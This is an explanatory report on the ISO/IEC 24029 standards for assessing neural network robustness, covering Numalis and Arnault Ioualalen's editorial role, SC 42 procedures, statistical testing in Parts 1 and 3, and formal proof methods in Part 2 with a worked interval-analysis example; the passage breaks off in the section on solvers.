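# Numalis and Arnault Ioualalen's role in the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on neural network robustness

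## Numalis, Arnault Ioualalen and the drafting of the standards

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether a network continues to perform as well when circumstances change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. Part 1, a technical report on existing methods, came out in March 2021. Part 2, an international standard on using mathematical proof, followed in August 2023, and Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Arnault Ioualalen is the editor of all three parts. He is chief executive of Numalis, a French company that sells software for checking neural networks.

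### Robustness, testing and proof

A neural network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. Training uses examples to set its many adjustable values. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the series, uses an image classifier as its example. Given an image x, the classifier uses the intensity of every pixel to compute a probability for each class on a fixed list (car, airplane and so on), then returns the most probable class as the label L(x). A perturbation, such as noise or a small rotation, turns x into a slightly different image x′. The label is stable around x, for a given set of perturbations, if L(x′) = L(x) for every x′ that those perturbations can produce.

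Networks often fail this condition in ways that are hard to foresee. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, the proposal that led to Part 2, cites adversarial examples, in which very small and specific changes to an input drastically change the output. It adds that networks generalise unevenly, so good results on some inputs may be poor evidence of how a network will perform on others.

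Testing every possible input is infeasible because there are too many. An ordinary colour image with n pixels can take up to 256³ⁿ different values. For an image of only 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 72,000 digits. To find out whether changing any one pixel can change the label of one such image, an engineer would have to check about 168 billion altered images, which is laborious but possible. If two pixels can change, the number rises to about 1.4 × 10²², which would take about 450,000 years to check at a billion images a second.

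Engineers therefore test a sample of inputs and infer the rest, which gives them a degree of confidence. A formal method instead treats the network as a mathematical object and reasons about a whole domain at once, where a domain is the set of possible inputs defined by attributes and limits the engineer has stated. The method proves that the property holds throughout the domain, finds a counterexample, or gives no answer. The last outcome is common enough to matter, because the calculations become very heavy as networks grow.

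### The company and its founder

Ioualalen earned two research master's degrees, in computing and mathematics, and then a doctorate in computer science, according to SIDO's *Arnault Ioualalen*, a speaker biography from a technology fair in Lyon. He taught and did research at the University of Perpignan (UPVD), and in 2015 co-founded Numalis to publish software based on formal methods.

Numalis says in an undated slide presentation that it has 23 full-time staff, three quarters of them engineers and PhDs, and more than 40 scientific articles. It also claims over two decades of research and development, which must include work done before the company existed. It tells customers that "probably" safe is not good enough in critical applications.

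Numalis's product, Saimple, is a static analyser, a program that examines another program without relying on individual test runs. It uses a technique called abstract interpretation. The user chooses an input, such as a photograph of a runway, and a type and intensity of noise. Saimple builds a single mathematical shape containing every version of the photograph that this noise could produce, then calculates how each layer of the network transforms the shape, rounding outward so that no possible result is left out. The final shape contains every output the network could give, along with some that it never would. If the whole shape lies in the region that the network labels "runway", every noisy version is guaranteed to receive that label. If part of the shape lies outside, there is no guarantee, and the cause may be a real weakness in the network or only the rounding.

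The slides list images, time series and tables of data as suitable inputs for Saimple, with language still at the research stage. They also describe the tool as covering decision trees and some other kinds of model besides neural networks. Its customers and partners are mostly in sectors where failure has serious consequences. Numalis' *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset*, the company's home page, displays the names of the railway operator SNCF, the engine maker Safran, the missile maker MBDA and the European Space Agency.

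### The committee and the powers of an editor

The drafting takes place in SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, which is the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its members are countries, represented by national standards bodies such as AFNOR for France, BSI for the United Kingdom and ANSI for the United States. ANSI also provides the secretariat. In *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, the chair, Wael William Diab (2024), reports 60 member countries in October 2023, 37 of them participating members and 23 observers, with about 250 delegates and experts at that month's meeting. Working Group 3, which covers trustworthiness and is convened by David Filip of Ireland, is responsible for the 24029 series.

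ISO (2020) lists the stages of a standard as proposal (10), preparation (20), committee (30), enquiry (40), approval (50) and publication (60). Experts in the working group write the text during preparation. At the committee stage, which some projects skip, national members comment on the draft, and successive drafts can circulate until the members reach consensus on the technical content. The main vote, on a Draft International Standard, comes at the enquiry stage. ISO (2022) requires approval by at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and applies the same test to any final draft. A technical report has a shorter path, with a ballot inside the committee.

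Abstentions do not count towards the percentage, and they can be numerous. In *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, Filip (2024) reports a mandate of 79.3% from a ballot on whether to start a project on the risks of generative AI. In that ballot, 23 countries voted in favour, 6 voted against and 11, more than a quarter of the total, abstained.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which govern the work, national bodies vote, not individual experts. A project leader, the person in charge of a document, must set aside the national point of view and act in an international capacity. An editor cannot simply declare consensus, which need not be unanimous but requires that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue.

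SC 42's member countries keep control over many decisions, including minor ones. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records that at the October 2024 meeting they voted on new deadlines, small clarifications of scope and the appointment of editors. One resolution only changed "Quality model" to "Quality models" in a title.

An editor still has a softer kind of influence. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026) includes the editors in the committee's leadership team, along with the chair and the convenors. The editor maintains the text that everyone else comments on and, in practice, often drafts the suggested replies to those comments. How much influence this gives the editor depends on how many other people propose their own wording.

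### From the first project to the third draft

Part 1 began in October 2018 at SC 42's second meeting, in Sunnyvale, California. The committee accepted a study group's report on robustness, created Working Group 3 and approved a technical report on assessing neural networks, with Ioualalen as editor. The first plan was to publish in August 2019. The following April the committee moved the date to 31 May 2020, which it also missed. The ISO catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) as 31 pages long and published in March 2021.

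The committee had by then started on Part 2. At its Tokyo meeting in October 2019 it agreed to hold a ballot on a new project about formal methods. The proposal has the document number N 478, and BSI put it on its website for public comment. Its stated purpose was to provide a methodology, on the ground that statistical and empirical methods can supply a first framework for validation while formal methods can establish properties that hold "on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". The proposal posed three questions for engineers:

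- Which property does the system need, and how can one translate it into terms that formal methods can prove?
- How can one express the proven property at a higher level?
- Which formal method suits that kind of property?

Translating between what an operator needs and what a formal method can prove is harder than it looks. An airport operator may want a camera system that recognises a runway in bad weather. A formal method cannot prove anything about "bad weather", but it can prove that the label stays the same for every change of brightness up to some limit. Somebody has to decide whether that limit is a fair stand-in for fog, and after the proof somebody has to tell the operator in plain language what it covers. N 478 was right to treat this translation as a large part of the problem, because a correct proof of the wrong property would be of little use to the airport.

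By October 2020 the committee listed Ioualalen as an editor of both parts. Nearly all the work on Part 2 took place during the pandemic, when SC 42 held its plenary meetings online. National bodies voted on the draft between 12 July and 4 October 2022, according to its cover (ISO/IEC, 2022). The committee then approved a request to mark the document as "horizontal", a label for standards of use across many fields, before ISO/IEC registered the text as a final draft in January 2023. ISO/IEC published the standard at the start of August 2023.

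The foreword of Part 2 records collaboration with JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, under the Vienna Agreement. Under that agreement, ISO and its European counterpart, CEN, cooperate on technical work so that they don't both write the same standard. The collaboration gave the document a route to adoption in Europe from the beginning.

Part 3 has gone more slowly. SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to ballot the project, which was approved on 21 August that year. In October 2024 Filip reported that progress was slower than expected, that the organisers had cancelled two project meetings for lack of contributions, and that the project needed "more robust expert engagement". There had been only two teleconferences on Part 3 since April, compared with six on a project about human oversight. The committee had already extended the schedule to 36 months, which set a publication deadline of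 21 August 2026.

The draft sent to the national bodies is dated 8 December 2025 in the copy on the Greek standards body's website (ISO/IEC, 2025). The Serbian standards body's entry for the draft shows that it reached stage 40.60, close of voting, on 28 April 2026. The ISO catalogue entry for Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, lists the same stage and a length of 16 pages. Neither entry shows a voting result or a later stage, so Part 3 appears to have missed its August deadline.

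In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 registered a preliminary Part 5 on applying the methodology to AI algorithms other than neural networks, and supported Ioualalen as its editor, according to its *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Working Group 3 considered asking for a formal ballot that October and concluded that the idea needed more work.

### How far the record supports Numalis's account

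Numalis states that Ioualalen "is the editor of all documents related to the ISO/IEC 24029 series". The cover and foreword of Part 2 credit the committee and name no individual, as is usual for ISO and IEC, but the committee's own papers support the company's statement. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records his confirmation as editor of Part 1 in 2018 and his reappointments in 2019 and 2020. Filip's 2024 report lists him as editor of Parts 1, 2 and 3, and the committee reappointed him for Part 3 that same week.

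The company is less careful about the documents themselves. Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) announced Part 1 as a "standard", but it is a technical report, which provides information and contains no requirements to comply with. The mistake is easy to make because ISO's online catalogue gives the report the stage label "International Standard published". The date errors on the company's standardisation page are less excusable. The page says Part 1 was published in 2019 and Part 2 in 2021, but they were published in 2021 and 2023. Part 1 was once due in 2019, which may explain the first error.

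Numalis also described Part 1 as the first AI standard "pushed by France". The committee's papers do list Ioualalen under France, and the French state and industry view standards work as strategic. AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) presents standardisation as a pillar of industrial policy and a means of sovereignty and influence. However, that strategy came years after Part 1 and is about standards in general, so it is not evidence of what France did for this series. No public document gives France's or any other member's vote on any of the parts. Part 2 must have cleared the 75% threshold to be published, but the margin and any opponents are unknown.

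Other contributors are almost as hard to find. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a page on a European site that tracks technology standards, lists Patrick Bezombes of France as "convenor" in connection with the Part 3 draft. Since Filip convenes the working group, the title probably refers to some other post. Dozens of people may have worked on these texts, and the visibility of one of them in the public papers doesn't mean he wrote everything.

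### The commercial interest

Numalis sells the kind of formal validation that Part 2 describes. On its home page it offers to "formally validate according to ISO/IEC 24029-2", and in its slides it promises that Saimple "ensures compliance" with the series. The company is open about the connection. On one slide it lists its two roles as making analysis tools and "writing international standards on AI robustness", and on its home page it tells clients that its work in the standards bodies gives them "a decisive advantage" under the European AI Act. In February 2020, a few months after SC 42 had agreed to ballot Part 2, Ioualalen spoke at a French industry conference as both chief executive of Numalis and an SC 42 expert. His subject, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen’s intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020), was the use of formal methods to validate the robustness of neural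 networks.

None of this breaks the rules. Standards committees rely largely on people whose employers have a stake in the result, because those people know the subject and their employers will pay for the travel. Formal verification of neural networks is a young and specialised field, and a committee that excluded everyone who sells it would have had few people left to write Part 2. Even with vendors allowed, the working group could not find enough contributors to hold its meetings on Part 3.

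Several facts also count against the suspicion that Numalis wrote a standard around its own product. Part 2 covers several families of formal methods, not only abstract interpretation. ISO and IEC had received no notice of patents needed to implement it, so competitors are free to build their own tools. As editor of Part 3, Ioualalen has worked on statistical methods, the main alternative to the methods his company is known for.

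Even so, a company that sells formal verification gains from an international standard on the subject, however fair the text is to every technique, because customers and regulators can then ask for the standard by number. The safeguard is the first ballot, in which national bodies decide whether the standard is needed at all, and they do object. In October 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and Germany all opposed a ballot on a proposed standard for the quality of generative AI's output, though the resolution passed anyway. The resolutions that appointed Ioualalen in 2024 record no objections.

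Those votes are a stronger safeguard when many informed people read the drafts, but experts are in short supply. If meetings fail for lack of contributions, the editor's text meets less resistance, and a national body without a specialist in formal methods is more likely to abstain or vote with the majority. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened with Part 2, because SC 42 has not published the comments from national bodies, the replies to them or the successive working drafts. Those documents would show who proposed which clause and what the committee rejected. The papers establish that Ioualalen was in charge of the drafting from 2018 onwards, but not how much of the wording is his.

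## Statistical and empirical testing in the 2021 overview and the draft third part

Part 1 describes how engineers can test a neural network, and the draft of Part 3 turns much of that description into requirements. The draft uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for recommendations.

### Robustness "under any circumstances"

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines a robust AI system as one that can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, although the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

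No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally. For example, a camera system will not find a runway with its lens covered. The primer *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024) gives a more usable definition, under which a model is robust if variations within a specified domain of changes do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. Engineers may disagree about the right tolerance, but once they agree on one, they can determine whether a system passes.

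Part 1 also discusses how robust a system must be in practice. It warns that "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is too vague a goal, because a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs. Its own example of a well-defined goal is only slightly more precise. The example restricts the inputs to the same domain and refers to a list of metrics, but it sets no limit on how much the inputs can change and no passing score.

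The workflow in Part 1 has six steps:

1. State the robustness goals and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol that covers their rationale, design, data and record-keeping.
3. Conduct the tests, in the real world, in simulation or both.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the system has met the goals, and return to an earlier step if it has not.

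For details of the protocol, ISO/IEC refer readers to the definition of a clinical investigation plan in a medical device standard. Medical researchers write such plans in advance partly so that nobody can pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. Step 6 weakens that protection because its suggested remedies for a failed test include modifying the metrics, so a team could pass without changing the network.

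### Performance measures and field trials

The tests in step 2 can be statistical, formal or empirical. Statistical methods give reproducible measurements on a specified dataset, and suit questions such as how many defective units a system produces. Formal methods provide proofs, and Part 2 covers them. Empirical methods depend on experiment, observation and expert judgement, so a second team may not get the same result. ISO/IEC say that none of these methods currently assesses robustness as a whole, and that evaluators normally combine them.

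Most of the statistical chapter lists performance measures. For networks that predict a number, these are the root mean square error, the maximum error and the correlation between predicted and actual values. For classifiers, the chapter first covers rates calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of actual positives that the network finds, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. The chapter also lists precision–recall and ROC curves, the area under the ROC curve, lift, balanced accuracy, the confusion matrix, hinge loss and Cohen's kappa.

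The list is long because any single measure can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 1,000 photographs of a runway show an obstacle. A network that always answers "clear" is 95% accurate and misses every obstacle. Its recall for obstacles is zero, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on the two classes, is 50%. The Matthews correlation coefficient also guards against unbalanced data:

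MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to +1, when every prediction is right. (The key beneath the formula in Part 1 mislabels the true negatives as false negatives.)

All of these measure performance, so an engineer has to compare results to assess robustness. Under the heading "Contrastive measures", Part 1 describes measuring performance on a reference dataset, repeating the measurement on datasets that represent the changed circumstances, and deeming the system robust if the drop is "sufficiently low". It gives no figure for "sufficiently low". It also states that there is no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant, and that the decision often rests on human judgement.

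The empirical chapter covers field trials, a posteriori testing (judging a system's output after the event) and benchmarking. A field trial tests a new system in the situations it is intended for, possibly with a restricted group of users. The chapter seems to draw on trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, a robot at a train station, software for timing fungicide sprays on Irish wheat, and a deep learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease in working clinics, judging by the order of the references in the Russian edition, GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022). For benchmarking, the references include US government tests of face recognition software and a paper on why readers should interpret rankings from medical imaging competitions with care.

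A field trial can reveal conditions that nobody thought to include in a dataset. But it is slow and hard to repeat, and a network that performs well during one winter at one airport may not do so during the next.

### Describing the domain in the Part 3 draft

Part 3 takes up only the statistical methods. ISO/IEC still list it as a draft, so the wording may yet change.

The draft repeats the phrase "under any circumstances", then adds that this general goal covers several related properties. Before testing, an organisation must document the system's intended domain, including its relevant attributes, and state whether the test concerns in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise, a poor microphone and technical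 words borrowed from English are all within its domain, but Austrian German is not. Testing the system on Austrian speakers does not imply that it is intended for them, but a buyer in Vienna can use the results to judge how well it would work there.

A change in the mix of inputs can also take a system out of its intended distribution. The draft's example is a system designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used by a group split 80 to 20. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the network is 98% accurate on men's speech and 90% accurate on women's, which gives 94% on an equal mix. If 80% of its users are women, accuracy falls to 91.6%, though the network processes each recording as before.

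The draft does not separate the two categories cleanly. Under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment", it also discusses distribution-shift robustness, which concerns data from a different distribution than the training data and so seems to belong in the other category. An engineer could reasonably put the same test in either category, but the requirement to document the choice lets an auditor see which one the engineer used.

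### Testing through the life of the system

The draft requires an organisation to assess robustness from a system's conception onwards. The organisation specifies its robustness objectives and metrics at the start, and before release it tests each part of the domain against that part's threshold. It must examine perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, because a network that tolerates rain or darkness alone may fail on a rainy night.

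Engineers often reduce the numerical precision of a network to fit it onto a smaller chip, and the rounding can change its outputs. A network that met its thresholds before this change may therefore fail them afterwards, so the draft recommends statistical tests to check. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds again, more or less often depending on the risk. If the network continues to learn, the organisation must test it on both the old and the new data distribution. This would catch, for example, a network that adapts to winter data but no longer performs well on summer data.

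Under "Verification and validation", ISO/IEC only recommend that organisations take care, as far as is reasonably practical, to keep the test data independent of the training data. If the two overlap, the network may be repeating answers it has learned, and the measured performance will be too high. This safeguard is important enough that a requirement, worded with "shall", would have been justified.

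### The drop in performance

The simplest measure in the draft is the contrastive measure from Part 1, with a decision rule added. Before the assessment, the organisation sets a threshold for the largest acceptable drop in performance. It then measures performance under expected and unexpected conditions with the same metric and calculates the difference. If the drop is smaller than the threshold, the system counts as robust for that property.

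For example, a hypothetical runway classifier is allowed to lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy when noise is added to photographs. It labels 96% of clear photographs correctly and 91% of noisy ones. The drop is 5 points, so the classifier fails.

The rule uses the measured drop without allowing for sampling error, which is risky with small samples. If the team used 1,000 clear photographs and a separate 1,000 noisy ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points, so the true drop could be just inside the limit. Similarly, a network with a measured drop of 2.5 points would pass even though its true drop might well exceed 3. Part 1 includes an appropriate statistical test among its criteria for a decision on robustness, and adding one to the draft's rule would be sensible.

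The type of dataset also matters. The draft calls data set-level contrastive when the normal and abnormal examples form two separate collections, which can differ in size and source. Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs, such as the same photograph with and without noise, whose members should differ only in the condition under test. Suppose the invented team had used 1,000 pairs, and that noise made 55 correct labels wrong and 5 wrong labels correct. The drop is again 5 points, but the confidence interval narrows to roughly 3.5 to 6.5, and the failure is no longer in doubt. Pairs also rule out the possibility that one collection contained harder photographs. They are difficult to obtain for natural conditions, since nobody can photograph the same aircraft at the same moment in fog and in sunshine. Engineers can add artificial fog, but then the result depends on how realistic the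 fog is.

### Failure rates and rare events

When engineers understand a perturbation well enough to generate it, they can test the system's response directly. They measure the percentage of test instances that fail, and the system passes if this is below a threshold set in advance. Several of the ISO/IEC examples come from CheckList, a method for testing language software. A tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks whether the output changes. In another test, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the software's confidence in a positive sentiment does not fall by more than a set amount.

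These tests often need no correct answers, because they compare one output with another. This makes them easier to run, but it also means that a network passes a stability test if it gives the same wrong label with and without the typing error.

Some failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Under "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering", the draft describes methods that estimate the probability of a violation and compare it with a critical probability chosen beforehand. In one of them, multi-level splitting, an engineer generates random noise patterns and scores each by how close it brings the network to changing its label. The engineer keeps the worst tenth, generates new patterns similar to those, and repeats the process until the surviving patterns do change the label. If that takes six cuts, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate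 requires far fewer trials than plain sampling. The method assumes that near misses lead towards failures, so it can overlook a small pocket of failures surrounded by patterns that come nowhere near changing the label.

The same part of the draft suggests measuring a network's uncertainty. Shannon entropy is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and the draft treats low entropy across predictions as a sign of robustness. Low entropy is a poor guide on its own, because a network can give a wrong answer high probability. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. It has a similar limitation, since the predictions can agree and still be wrong.

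For adversarial examples, the draft has testers measure how often the network misclassifies inputs under perturbations up to a fixed size. They use the network's gradients to search for perturbations that cause errors, which is a much harsher test than random noise. If the search finds none, such perturbations may still exist.

### Measures for comparison only

The draft says that engineers should use two of its measures to compare models, not in isolation as an absolute assessment. One estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's decision. If the top label scores 2 points higher than the runner-up, and each unit of change in the input can reduce that gap by at most 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the decision. However, the method estimates this maximum, the steepest slope, from samples. If the slope is steeper somewhere between them, the true safe distance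 is shorter than the estimate.

The other measure is the curvature of the network's output, on the theory that a simpler output shape indicates a more robust network. Curvature can help rank two candidate networks, but there is no obvious curvature at which a runway detector becomes safe enough. ISO/IEC also caution that cross-validation, in which engineers retrain a network on different portions of the data, gives only a rough estimate of how well performance will hold up.

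### Thresholds without values

The draft's main decision rules depend on thresholds, but it gives no values for them. Organisations have to derive the numbers from the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice, and justify them in writing. A universal figure would be wrong almost everywhere, because a drop of 3 points might be trivial in a photo album and unacceptable in a medical device. Real projects take their targets from the application. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report for the EU's aviation safety agency with Ioualalen among its authors, gives targets of 10% word errors for transcribing air traffic control and 95% accuracy for finding damage on aircraft.

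Without the thresholds, however, a buyer would learn very little from "assessed according to Part 3". Two suppliers could follow the same procedure, one allowing a drop of 1 point and the other a drop of 20. The draft also permits an organisation that set no threshold at the outset to define one during development, based on a baseline performance evaluation. This is practical for new applications, where nobody knows what is achievable, but it lets a developer see how the network performs and then choose a limit it will meet. The only check is the written justification, which is effective only if somebody competent reads it.

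### What a clean sample can show

Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 independent samples from the intended domain and the network fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, that is about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

This is useful evidence, and it would be enough for many products, but it does not rule out a failure. A system that handles 10,000 images a day could have an error rate just under the limit and still make nearly ten mistakes a day. To support a limit of one in a million, the engineer would need about three million samples without an error.

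The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Three thousand frames from a video of one landing are closer to one independent sample than to 3,000. The bound does not apply to an attacker, who searches for inputs that fail rather than choosing them at random.

In the draft, ISO/IEC describe the statistical reliability methods as "not sound", meaning that a network can pass them and still violate the property. They add that the methods can explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. The first claim is generous, because sampling can reach any region of the space but can test only a tiny fraction of the points in it. The second is correct and valuable, since a single confirmed counterexample disproves a claim that the network never fails.

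## Mathematical proof of robustness in the 2023 standard

Part 2 deals with showing that a network has no failures anywhere in a stated domain, which sampling cannot do. In the ISO/IEC procedure, an engineer first builds a formal model that captures every possible behaviour of the system, then states a requirement mathematically, and finally applies a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

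The first step is easier for a neural network than for most software, because a trained network is already a mathematical function with every value written down. The second step is harder, because nobody can write an equation for "a picture of a car". The engineer has to start from particular pictures instead, or work with inputs simple enough to describe in numbers.

The free English previews of Part 2 end early in clause 5, partway through the text on sensitivity, and ISO/IEC charge 135 Swiss francs for the full 23 pages. AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024) is a complete translation, available free online. The Azerbaijani standards institute declares it identical to the 2023 text, although the approval date is blank in the online copy. The translation uses the same verb form for "shall" and "should", so readers cannot tell from it which of the later provisions are binding. It also mistranslates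 the logical term "sound" as the word for audible sound.

### Local and global robustness

A local property concerns inputs close to a given input. In the ISO/IEC example, a network has correctly classified a photograph of a car, and the property is that it gives the same label when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees in either direction. Testing every whole degree would check eleven angles, while a proof covers every angle in the range, including fractional ones such as 3.2 degrees.

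The guarantee applies only to that photograph. To cover a test set of 10,000 photographs, an engineer has to attempt 10,000 proofs, and a result such as "proved for 94% of the photographs" is again a statistic about a sample. Its usefulness depends on how representative the photographs are.

A global property covers all possible inputs. ISO/IEC consider this practical where each input has a meaning, as in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, because an engineer can state the valid range of each quantity. A single pixel has no such meaning. No classifier can be stable around every input, because close to the boundary between two labels some tiny change will switch the label. A global property therefore usually requires something other than stability, such as "never advise a descent when the other aircraft is directly below".

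### The four properties

Clause 5 defines stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary over a domain. An engineer can ask whether the variation is under a given threshold (a closed question) or what the largest stable domain is (an open question). ISO/IEC recommend stability for decisions such as classification, where the engineer knows the answer should be similar throughout the domain. They advise against it for chaotic systems, except to compare networks. As with the statistical tests, a proof of stability does not show that the original label was right, so the engineer has to check that separately.

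Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change, and AZSTAND describes it as especially suitable for networks that predict a number. The engineer sets a bound and checks whether the output stays within it. For a network that estimates the remaining life of an engine part, the requirement might be that a one-degree error in the temperature reading never shifts the estimate by more than ten hours.

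Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, and the engineer compares the ranking with what an expert would expect. In one example, the most relevant pixels for identifying a vehicle should lie on a particular part of it, such as the wheels. Part 2 notes that experts may disagree, and that two networks with completely different rankings may both be acceptable. It suggests that the protocol include a way to settle such conflicts, such as a vote. People therefore still have to judge whether a ranking makes sense, even when a formal method has proved what the ranking is.

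Reachability concerns a network that controls something over many steps. The engineer describes states the system must avoid, such as a collision, or must reach, and asks whether the system can enter them from a given set of starting states. This requires a model of both the network and its environment.

The 2023 standard separates a property from a criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the property holds. A stability criterion must define at least the space of input values, the space of output values and the expected property, and it must apply to the whole domain rather than a set of examples. An engineer may use it to compare two networks only if both perform the same task, the domain is the same and the criterion proves the same objective. For example, if one network has a proof for rotations of 5 degrees and another has a proof for 2 degrees, the proofs don't establish which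 network is better.

### A worked proof

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, and let the network compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs class A when the margin h₁ − h₂ is positive, and class B otherwise. The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is standard in real networks. At the point (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so the margin is 1 and the network outputs A. The requirement is that it still outputs A when each input changes by up to e.

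The simplest form of abstract interpretation, the technique behind Numalis's Saimple, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The lowest value of the sum x₁ + x₂ is 1.5 − 2e, and the highest value of the difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 + 2e. The margin is therefore at least (1.5 − 2e) − (0.5 + 2e) = 1 − 4e. At e = 0.1 this bound is 0.6, which proves stability at every point in the domain.

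At e = 0.3 the bound is −0.2, so the method cannot determine whether the network is stable. The network is stable there, with a smallest margin of 0.4. The bound is lower than this because the calculation combined the lowest h₁, which occurs when x₁ is 0.7, with the highest h₂, which occurs when x₁ is 1.3, and no single input can produce both.

One of two ways to recover the proof is to split the domain at x₁ = 1. If x₁ is between 0.7 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.8. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.3, h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.1. The margin is at least 0.1 in both halves, so the network is stable across the whole domain.

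The other way is to keep track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. At e = 0.3 the difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and over that range the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. This gives

h₂ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the upper bound on h₂ gives an expression whose smallest value is 0.35, at (0.7, 0.2). This value is close to the true minimum and is enough for a proof.

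The property is false at e = 0.6. The input (1, −0.1) is in the domain and gives h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.1, so the network outputs B. The table compares the smallest margin that each calculation can guarantee with the true smallest margin.

| e | Interval bound | Straight-line bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 |

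For these values of e, the true minimum of the margin is 1 − 2e, so the network is stable for every e below 0.5. At e = 0.5, the margin can reach zero.

The same network illustrates sensitivity and relevance. As long as e is at most 0.25, the margin equals 2x₂, so a change of 0.1 in x₂ changes the margin by 0.2, and x₁ has no effect. An expert who expected x₁ to matter would reject the network on relevance even though it has passed on stability.

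### The maximum stable space

The chapter on formal methods in Part 1 calls the open-ended version of the question the "maximum stable space". ISO/IEC list solvers, optimisation techniques and abstract interpretation as ways to prove such a property, and explain the principle of abstract interpretation in an annex. The other goal the chapter describes is interpolation stability, which applies to networks that estimate a value between known points. Engineers can prove it with uncertainty analysis.

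In the worked example, the maximum stable space is every e below 0.5. Analysis with intervals proves stability only for e below 0.25, and analysis with straight lines only for e below about 0.417, so both methods give safe underestimates.

This exposes a gap in the rules for comparing networks, which require the same task, domain and objective but not the same method. An engineer who measured one copy of this network with intervals and another with an exact solver could conclude that the second was twice as robust as the first. Anyone comparing two suppliers' figures also needs to know which verifier produced each one and how long it ran.

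### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer. A verifier that uses intervals is sound but incomplete, as the result at e = 0.3 shows. According to the web guide *Soundness and Completeness*, any fault an adversarial attack finds is real, but an attack may miss faults and cannot prove robustness. The two methods work well together. At e = 0.6, an attack could quickly find the counterexample (1, −0.1), which would save the engineer from looking for a proof that does not exist.

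In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe incomplete methods as "unable to check all properties", which is slightly misleading. The more important limitation is that an incomplete method can fail to prove a true property, even one it is designed to check.

Part 2 is right to list an inconclusive result as a separate outcome, because a supplier under pressure could easily report "no counterexample found" as a proof.

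### Solvers

A solver translates the whole network into constraints and looks for an input that satisfies them while breaking the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. Part 2 covers two main kinds of solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers determine whether the constraints have a solution. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers optimise a quantity, such as the smallest margin, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

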